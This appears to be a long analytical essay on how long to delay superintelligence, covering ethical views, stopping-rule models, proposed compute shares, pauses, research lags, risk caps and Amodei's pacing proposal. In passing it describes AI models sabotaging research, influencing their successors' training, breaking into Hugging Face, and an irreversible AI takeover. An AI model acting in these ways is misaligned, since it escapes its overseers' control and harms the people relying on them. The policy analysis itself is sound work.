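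Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one view implies, while less careful readers conclude that humanity should hurry. Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction on the forum, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible. Bostrom still defended the exercise, arguing that ethics is complicated and it helps to study one part at a time. He does not think the person-affecting view is correct overall, but says it may deserve a vote in what he calls a moral parliament, in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. On consent, he argued that a patient who has the final say on treatment can still want to know the odds.

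This is a fair defence of the models, but a weaker one of the slogan about the harbour, which sounds like advice to everyone and will be remembered by many more people than its conditions. Another critic on the forum, Habryka, pointed out that the paper also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this is true only on one view. The analogy also leaves out the risk to later generations, since a patient's children survive a failed operation.

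### The wish that humanity continue

Kulveit's main objection was that counting the years people alive today would live leaves out other things they want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. A person-affecting view could include these wishes, since they belong to existing people. Bostrom replied that the paper covers concern for relatives. Old people who love their grandchildren may want a later launch than would suit themselves, but young people who love their grandparents may want an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. The wish that the world not end doesn't cancel in this way, and Bostrom said it belonged in an analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside for future work that might never get done.

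Whether the omission matters depends on how strong the wish is, and commenters on the forum disagreed about that. One reader argued that it is weak, citing falling birth rates, the slow response to climate change and a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. Habryka answered that governments plan the storage of nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such plans than on their present citizens, and often leave debts to future ones. This evidence suggests that people care about humanity's future, though less than about themselves, while the models assume they don't care about it at all.

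Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. These people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

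## How long to wait when future generations count

Total utilitarianism, the best-known impersonal view, ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain, no matter who enjoys it or when they live. Delaying superintelligence by a few years would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the world would contain different people than it would have without the delay. A person-affecting view that counts only people who would exist either way would therefore leave out nearly everyone born after that.

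### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom worked out what a total utilitarian loses when technology arrives late. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each of them, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Every second of delay in settling those stars then costs more than 10 trillion lives that people could have lived. (If minds could run on computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.)

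Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, starting it 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of it. Extinction would lose all of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point also saves 1 per cent on average. A one-point reduction is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, or more if the future could last several billion. The number of stars makes no difference, since it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

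Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should above all reduce existential risk, which he defined as the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Other views reach the same conclusion if they add up value across people and don't discount it merely because it comes later. He also noted that someone with a person-affecting view would care more about speed, and in 2026 he developed this idea into detailed models.

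### Why the wait has to end

The figure of 10 million years counts only the time lost and assumes that waiting is safe. If dangers unrelated to advanced AI instead have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. At that rate, a ten-year wait reduces the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so lowering the risk from AI by one point justifies waiting about ten years, one-millionth of the essay's figure.

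Damon Binder published a simple rule in 2021 for when to stop waiting. Let p be the chance that a launch of superintelligence would succeed, and h the yearly background risk. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, and the chance of both after t years is

e^(−ht) × p(t)

Waiting raises this chance as long as the yearly proportional increase in p is greater than h. If a year of safety work raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, the proportional gain is 2.5 per cent, far more than a background risk of 0.1 per cent. When the proportional gain falls to 0.1 per cent a year, it is time to launch. Gan uses the same comparison to value a month of pausing.

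If the risk of a failed launch falls at a steady rate r, the rule is to launch when that risk reaches h/(h + r). The table shows the results for a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Background risk a year | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

The rule also limits how long a wait can be worthwhile. Safety work can at best raise the chance of success from 80 to 100 per cent, and at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, 223 years of waiting would cancel that whole gain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If those were the only danger, the limit would be more than 190,000 years. Almost all the pressure to launch therefore comes from human-made dangers, and a society that reduced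 them could take longer over AI.

Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all other risks and that every success is equally good. If superintelligence left much of the background risk in place, the loss from waiting would be smaller than the table implies. If some successes were much better than others, a longer wait might be worthwhile to get a better one.

### Carlsmith's figures

The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, applied this kind of reasoning to what he calls idealised restraint. In this scenario, every developer slows down, people start and stop the slowdown for good reasons, and the only side effect is a delay in AI's benefits. He calls ignoring future people in this decision a glaring moral omission, but he also considers people alive today.

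Carlsmith puts the yearly background risk at 0.75 per cent for an average person and 0.1 per cent for civilisation, or about 10 per cent a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, he finds that another year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Someone concerned only with civilisation's survival should use the lower end of that range, and someone concerned only with the living should use a figure of about 0.75. (Both figures are slightly too high, because a year's delay loses nothing in cases where the launch would have failed anyway. At a 20 per cent risk of failure they become 0.08 and 0.6 points.)

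These thresholds are easy to meet when AI is very dangerous. If the risk is 20 per cent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, which justifies waiting on either view. If the risk keeps falling by a tenth each year, someone who counts only the living should launch after about ten years, at a risk of 6.6 per cent, while someone who counts only civilisation should wait 29 years. Someone who cares equally about both should wait about 16. Bostrom's basic model gave only eight months for the same case because it used a death rate three times as high.

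Carlsmith thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least several years. His main doubt is that the background risk might rise during the delay, for example if AI models already available by then made it easier to create biological weapons. That would be a reason to pause early, before such models exist, whereas Bostrom prefers to pause at the end, when researchers have the finished system to study. Weaker AI could also make the wait safer by improving medicine or defences against disease.

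He criticises advocates of restraint who want developers to wait for a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. In the example above, a society that insisted on a risk of 0.01 per cent would wait 43 years longer than Binder's rule recommends. It would reduce the risk from AI by less than one percentage point while accepting about four percentage points of risk from other sources.

### When faster progress is safer

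Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further and argue that slowing technology down can raise the total risk. They imagine technology moving through a series of levels, each with its own yearly hazard. To get the total hazard, they multiply each level's yearly hazard by the time spent there and add up the results. Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level.

Suppose technology must pass through three stages before the world becomes safe. Each lasts 20 years, and their yearly hazards are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, so the cumulative hazard is 0.10. Moving through the stages twice as fast cuts it to 0.05. Stopping at the first stage would avoid the more dangerous second stage, but the cumulative hazard would reach 0.10 after a century and keep rising indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about going back to the technology of 1924. The world might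 be safer for a while, but it would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

A second reason for speed is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In the model, the yearly hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, the same condition that made Jones's planner so cautious about AI.

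In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But the argument is weaker when danger comes from each advance rather than from time spent at a given level. In a passage of that version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that just running a risky experiment sooner doesn't change its risk. If running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, faster growth increases the total risk from experiments.

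We can see how the two effects combine by adding a hazard of 0.40 from the advances themselves to the three-stage example and assuming that this hazard doubles when the speed of progress doubles.

| Speed of progress | Hazard from time spent | Hazard from advances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Present | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A quarter | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

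Progress at half the present speed is safest here. A permanent halt is the worst choice, because the risk that builds up over time would then grow without limit. If advances were equally dangerous at any speed, going faster would lower the total risk. For AI, much therefore depends on whether safety researchers need time between one model and the next.

The argument also assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools and policies improve on their own timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Many worries about AI follow this pattern, with models improving quickly while laws and safety research lag behind. Slowing only frontier AI would also let most other technology, including vaccines, keep advancing.

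Their own simulation suggests that a temporary delay would lower humanity's chance of long-term survival only slightly. That chance is about 65 per cent in the simulation, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Holding all technology still for ten years would lower it by about the same amount. A ten-year delay to AI would therefore be worthwhile if making AI safer raised the chance of survival by even one percentage point. The case against permanent stagnation is strong, but it gives little reason to oppose a pause of a few years that researchers use well.

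Carl Shulman doubted the link between wealth and safety when an earlier draft appeared in 2019. A commenter who agreed with him in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that rich countries can have this fear too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They also say their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from richer societies regulating more strictly.

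### Would an AI civilisation make up for the loss?

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues that the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* fits asteroids better than AI. A large enough asteroid could end complex life on Earth and leave the stars empty. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist, and they might build a civilisation and settle the stars themselves. Barnett thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but wouldn't destroy the 10²³ future lives. The case for delay would then have to rest on the interests of people alive today, many of whom might live longer if AI came sooner.

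A reader named Denkenberger replied that this argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. With so many lives at stake, a difference of one part in a billion would still matter enormously. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, which would gain some extra years of human control, a very short time in the life of a galaxy. Denkenberger pointed out that this requires a later takeover to be certain, because even a 1 per cent chance of avoiding one would involve astronomical stakes.

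Denkenberger is right about the size of the stakes but doesn't show which future would be better. If we have no idea whether AI systems would make better or worse use of the universe than humans, the far future alone gives us no reason to prefer either. To favour delay on these grounds, we have to believe that an AI civilisation would probably be worse, perhaps because its members would feel nothing or would suffer. Barnett sees no reason why a sophisticated computer mind should lack moral value. Another reader pointed out that AI could help someone create a disease that killed everyone before machines could keep the power stations running, which would leave neither a human nor an AI civilisation.

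### Does delay make AI safer in the long run?

Barnett also doubts that delay would lower the risk by much. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and Barnett thinks AI is improving in the same way. Halting development would interrupt that process. This argument, like Gans's case for learning by using, works only for faults that people survive. One reader added that societies adapt more easily to gradual change, so learning from use could also be a reason to go slower.

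This reflects Barnett's broader doubt about predicting the far future. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 30 years, so he sees no reason to trust claims about what an AI policy will do over a billion. A reader named Guthmann replied that someone watching the first humans appear could not have predicted history, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate and that chimpanzees would decline. Extinction is easier to reason about than most long-run effects because it is permanent, but advocates of delay still need evidence that a delay of five years would make it less likely.

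Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Carlsmith's figures support both judgements for anyone who counts only the living. Such a person would need each year of delay to cut the risk by 0.75 points, and the first delay cuts it by ten points a year while the second cuts it by only a tenth of a point. For civilisation alone, the ten-year delay would roughly break even. (Barnett says that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die during a ten-year delay. At the present rate, about 620 million would die in total, and AI could not have saved all of them.) Barnett and Carlsmith therefore disagree less about ethics than it first appears. They disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is and how much safer a year's delay would make it.

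### Cures forgone for people who may never exist

Some critics object to giving possible people any weight, because with 10²³ of them, the interests of everyone alive today would count for almost nothing. Others accept some concern for the future but think it wrong to make sick people wait for cures so that strangers may one day be born. Shulman and Thornley's democratic objection to very large safety budgets also applies here, since voters might reject a policy that would sacrifice their lives for the far future.

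The living also gain from a safer launch. In the example where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first ten years of waiting improve the average living person's chances, so the case for waiting that long doesn't depend on future generations. Waiting longer requires a sacrifice from the living. Waiting the full 29 years would raise civilisation's chance of survival from about 92 to 96 per cent, but lower the average living person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from about 86 to 80 per cent.

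So even if people alive today get almost no weight, they lose only about 6 percentage points of their chance of a long life in this example, because background risk limits how long it makes sense to wait. That is still equivalent to close to 500 million people missing out on a long life. A total utilitarian would accept this loss, and someone with a strict person-affecting view would refuse it. People in between have to decide how much of their own chance of a long life they would give up to raise humanity's chance of having a future by 4 points.

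The sacrifice would be smaller if weaker AI could deliver many of the cures during the wait. Carlsmith discusses Aguirre's proposal to build AI tools that help people without combining general ability, independence and great power. Carlsmith suspects that relying on such tools would mean giving up more of the benefits than their supporters hope. Barnett, who is more pessimistic, thinks the general-purpose agents that worry people are also the ones that would speed up medicine most. Extra medical research in 1925 could not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries that didn't yet exist, such as industrial helium liquefaction. If curing ageing also needs progress across the whole economy, better medical software alone will do little for people who are old today.

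## What limits on compute and waiting periods buy and cost

Bostrom and Carlsmith work out how long a planner should wait, but a government can't pick the date on which superintelligence arrives. It can only restrict what inspectors can check, such as how a company uses its chips or which models help with its research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, by IFP's count, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four restrictions the government could place on American companies.

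The group is confident that strict limits would make sense from a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. In the group's worked example, if development continues at full speed, AI surpasses the best human experts at virtually all mental work 18 months after the milestone, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time.

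### Four ways to slow a developer

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would only need to confirm that no chips were training or improving models. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company that expected the pause could generate training data in advance and use it afterwards.

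Training could resume slowly if companies had to reserve minimum shares of their compute for other uses. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors would need the same access as employees, because a company could disguise capabilities research as sales. For example, it could let an outside firm use its model to produce training data and then buy that data. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

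The group would make companies publish whatever research they do with the safety share, so that auditors don't have to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay for all of it and then have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might also keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which could make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5 per cent, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raising it if the safety research turns out well.

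A lag would bar a new model from carrying out or assisting AI research until a set time after it finished training, nine months in the example. The public could use the model straight away, so outsiders would see it at work before it began helping to build its successor. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. It would have little effect if AI speeds up research only slightly, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the lag. Auditors would have to look at what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which would be harder if safety work were exempt.

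The group's ideal is a cap on risk itself, for example 1 per cent a month for each company. Outside assessors would estimate the chance of catastrophe from each company's plans, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could meet the cap by any means that worked, such as switching to a safer method that needed ten times the compute, or withdrawing a model it had caught trying to influence its successor's training. Neither step would help it meet a minimum share of compute.

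A risk cap is also easier to abuse than the other options. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked, and no one could prove bias. A company would also get little credit in a monthly estimate for research whose benefits come years later.

Three companies each at the limit of 1 per cent a month for 30 months would reach a total hazard of 0.9, or a 59 per cent chance of catastrophe. The group admits that the limit is enormous compared with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose 1 per cent because it thinks good regulation in the United States alone might reduce the total risk only to about 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead of China.

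### Limiting risk and delay together

Gan turns this example into a model to test whether a government could cap monthly risk and also promise that no stage of AI progress would arrive more than a year late. The one-year limit is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped, and Gan treats it as fixed. Whether the government could do both depends on how productive safety research is.

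The monthly hazard in the model is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e⁻ˢ

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from the current model and from every later one. Without that protection, hazard rises steeply with capability. At full speed, three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three of the 18 months.

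When 5 per cent of compute goes to safety research, each month of research reduces all later hazard by about 8 per cent. Returns diminish, so putting all the compute into safety, 20 times that share, builds knowledge only 2.7 times as fast. At that rate, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months.

Gan caps the total hazard at 4.9 per cent a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. With no safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap, which means a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the cap, and that would take at least 17.2 months with every chip doing safety research.

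Development takes 18 months at full speed and may finish up to 12 months late, so 30 months are available. At the productivity Gan assumes, the safety research would take 17.2 months using all of the company's compute. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could both complete the research and limit the delay to 12 months. Productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level for the research to fit in 30 months. In practice it must be higher, because a company that used all its compute for safety would never build the model.

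Gan's solution is to do the safety research first. For a year, the developer puts all its compute into safety and trains nothing stronger. It then follows its original development path, with every model arriving exactly a year late. Suppose it starts with 100,000 chips and would have used 50,000 of them for capability research. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so a year later it has the equivalent of 400,000 chips, and 50,000 is only an eighth of them. Its compute keeps growing at the same rate as on the original schedule, so an eighth remains enough throughout, and the other seven eighths can keep going to safety research.

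This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The plan needs productivity above 0.57 mainly because training stronger models adds step hazard, which doubles the danger at the end, so researchers have to halve the hazard one more time. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't determine whether any plan would work.

### What customers give up

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss would feel larger than that, because they get nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is low because services become much more valuable later. At full speed, five years of service are worth almost 14 times as much as two.

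A government with better evidence about productivity could choose a cheaper plan. The table compares three plans and gives productivity as a multiple of the assumed level.

| Plan | Lowest productivity that works | Service value lost over five years | Service value lost over two years | Catastrophe probability at assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
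| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute for safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |

If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, it could choose the 7.5-month plan and cut the five-year loss by more than two thirds. The 12-month plan that returns to a 5 per cent share would exceed the monthly cap at the assumed productivity, even though its total risk is not much higher.

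Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the developer does. A company that served no customers for two and a half years would probably struggle to pay for that growth. If its compute did not grow during the year of safety research, the company would need half of that compute for development afterwards. The lowest workable productivity would then rise from 0.69 to about 0.78 by Gan's equations. If growth remained slow after that, the company would also miss the deadline.

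### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the one-year lead all come from the AI Futures Project's example, as does the assumed productivity. Gan set productivity at the level where a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, because the group guessed that good regulation could lower it by about that much. A productivity of 0.57 therefore means 57 per cent of that guessed level.

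Someone with a lower estimate of the danger would need much less safety research to meet the same cap. With a 10 per cent risk at full speed, Gan's equations call for at least six months of all-out safety work instead of 17, and about a fifth of the assumed productivity. (When Gan tries lower risks, the cap falls in proportion, so the required productivity stays the same.)

The plan also depends on early safety research still applying to later models. If half of that knowledge loses its value as models advance, the 12-month plan requires research to be more productive than assumed. Some loss seems likely. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, as Amodei believes, researchers may also learn little from today's models about systems that outperform every human expert.

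### Early or late safety work

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start lowers it more. Safety knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the scenario, and the model in use during an early pause is still fairly harmless. A pause near the end keeps a very dangerous model in use for longer, and little future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. A pause that begins after about month 17 raises the total risk.

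Bostrom favours a late pause because researchers can learn more from a stronger system. Gan finds that an immediate pause is best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months. If half the early knowledge also loses its value, the best start moves to about month nine, but waiting until then improves the result only from 30 to 27 per cent.

A developer can also do safety work early without pausing. In the companion paper on allocating compute, Gan takes the extra safety compute from customers, so every model arrives on time and the developer keeps its full lead. Giving up the equivalent of about two months of customer service lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent. Most of the extra work should come early, partly because customers lose less while models are weak and compute is scarce.

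That result partly reflects the assumption that safety researchers' progress depends on their share of the compute, not the amount. In the scenario, 5 per cent of the compute is eight times as much at the end as at the start, yet it produces no more knowledge. If extra chips did help, as they do in capability research, the case for doing more of the safety work later would be stronger.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late. It expects advanced models to help with safety research and government, which would make each month near the end worth much more than one at the start. Gan agrees that a late delay is worthwhile if safety research becomes productive enough as models or compute grow, or if the danger continues after the 18 months.

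Gan tests the group's options in ten versions of how safety research might work. Minimum shares of compute lower the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause with safety work lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of a cap on monthly risk ranges from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase, and the effect of a lag ranges from a 36-point decrease to a 12-point increase. The cap and the lag can raise the probability because they slow developers most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

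A government that doesn't know how safety research will develop therefore has a good reason to start with minimum shares or an early pause. If safety research achieved nothing, though, even minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model.

### Why a pause between countries gets harder to keep

Because compute is growing, one developer loses little by starting a year late, but a pause between rival countries is harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first, the follower gets about four fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

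If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same while their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme could close the gap faster. After two years, it could do so in less than six months. The leader then has less time to discover cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the follower could catch up in 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

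If each country also does safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest of these periods. Gan's dates suggest that inspections would have to become cheaper or faster as the pause went on. But the dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs, so they don't show that a five-year pause is impossible. An agreement could also last longer if it limited the growth of compute, since that growth shortens the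 time needed to catch up.

One country's safety rules can increase the danger for everyone if the other country keeps racing. In the same model, a risk cap or a research lag in the leading country lowers the risk from its own AI but raises the global risk. Both rules delay the leader late in development, when AI systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly.

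### Waiting periods so far

The waits that companies and governments have tried are much shorter than a year. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Like any deployment delay, the wait before release gives officials time to find problems but doesn't necessarily slow the developer's research.

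In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. During the pause, engineers tightened security where models train and expanded monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that meeting the stricter standards had significant costs and delayed its research significantly.

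After the two weeks, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company ran smaller ones to test its safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September and later that month suspended the launch of another model over safety concerns, as reported in Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026).

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of repairs is good evidence that the company used the time, but it doesn't show how much safer the next model will be.

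### Sixty to ninety days between models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own frontier models as an experiment.

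The proposed wait resembles the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag but is at most a third as long. Its effect depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a company lost all of that help for 90 days, it would do about 45 days' worth of its usual research, so its next model would come about 45 days later. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models could still help. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same loss would delay the next model by about 81 days. The same rule would therefore slow companies much more once AI did most of the research.

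A complete stop of that length would reduce risk only modestly in Gan's scenario. If capability research and compute growth stopped for 90 days at the Automated Coder stage while ordinary safety work continued, the risk would fall from 75 to about 66 per cent. A 14-day stop would lower it to about 74 per cent. A waiting period stops less work than a complete stop, but it applies again to each new model.

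In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström assumes that six more generations of models will pass before humans can no longer stop AI. A 14-day wait for each would then delay that point by at most 84 days, even if research stopped completely during every wait. Using METR's figure, the delay would be at most about 42 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, both members of Congress, also want to go further than Amodei and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

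The longer wait would still need a workable definition of a "significantly" better model. A company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none was a significant improvement. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research that improves capability from permitted uses such as safety testing, a problem the nine-month lag also raises. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that inspectors will have enough power. Companies could game the risk reports, and evaluators at the leading developers have not had the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

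Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. Häggström adds that Amodei will not impose even the 60-to-90-day wait on Anthropic without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

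## Whether the costs are choices or fixed limits

Amodei calls a general pause infeasible, and people who work on AI safety often make a broader argument of the same kind. It has three steps:

1. Developers in a competitive market will accept only a small safety cost.
2. Larger costs are therefore infeasible.
3. Work on infeasible measures is wasted, so researchers and governments should concentrate on cheap ones.

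Leike's worry that even a 10 per cent alignment tax might be too much is a version of the argument's first step. If the whole argument is right, calculating the best length for a pause or the best share of GDP to spend on safety has little practical use, because nobody will accept that much delay or spend that much.

The first step is a prediction about what developers will accept, and its record is mixed. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring each added about 20 per cent or more to compute costs. OpenAI took on the monitoring after its models had broken into another company's systems. The costs developers will accept seem to depend a good deal on what has recently gone wrong.

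The second step would be faulty even if the prediction were perfect, because it infers what developers can do from what they will do.

### Unwilling and unable

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the philosopher David Estlund considers a man who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to stop. By Estlund's test, people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. The man easily passes this test, so his selfishness explains why he doesn't try but doesn't excuse him.

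By this test, an AI company can clearly hold back its next model for six months, though it might lose customers and staff and fall behind its competitors. A chief executive who tried this alone might be fired, but the board could have chosen to do it. When a company says it can't slow down, it often means that slowing down wouldn't make the world safer because a rival would build the same thing, and it may well be right.

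The two claims are easy to confuse because the word "infeasible" doesn't specify who is acting, what they would do, what outcome they are after or in what circumstances. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, argue that a claim about feasibility has to include all four. They distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture. Soft constraints only make success less likely, and people can change them over time.

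Almost everything that holds back a slowdown of AI is a soft constraint, but how firmly it holds depends on who is acting. Amodei, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures:

| Who acts | Outcome they want | Main obstacle |
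|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own next model arrives a year late | Lost revenue and lost lead |
| One company | The world's best model arrives a year late | Rivals catch up within months |
| The US government | American models arrive a year late | Congress and the president have to want it |
| The US government | The world's best model arrives several years late | Chinese developers catch up within about a year |
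| The United States and China | The world's best model arrives several years late | Each has to trust or check the other |

The second row is effectively fixed for the company. Among American companies, it isn't fixed for the government, which can bind all of them at once. Likewise, China's progress limits what the United States can achieve alone, but the two countries could remove that limit together. Gan's one-year deadline isn't fixed either, since an agreement or tighter chip controls could lengthen it.

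Gilabert and Lawford-Smith measure how feasible something is by the chance of success if the agent tries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that Congress will seriously try to slow every American developer for a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would succeed if it tried. The chance that Congress will bring about a slowdown is then 3 per cent, but the feasibility of its doing so is 60 per cent. If campaigners raised the chance of an attempt to 20 per cent, the chance of a slowdown would rise to 12 per cent, while its feasibility would stay the same.

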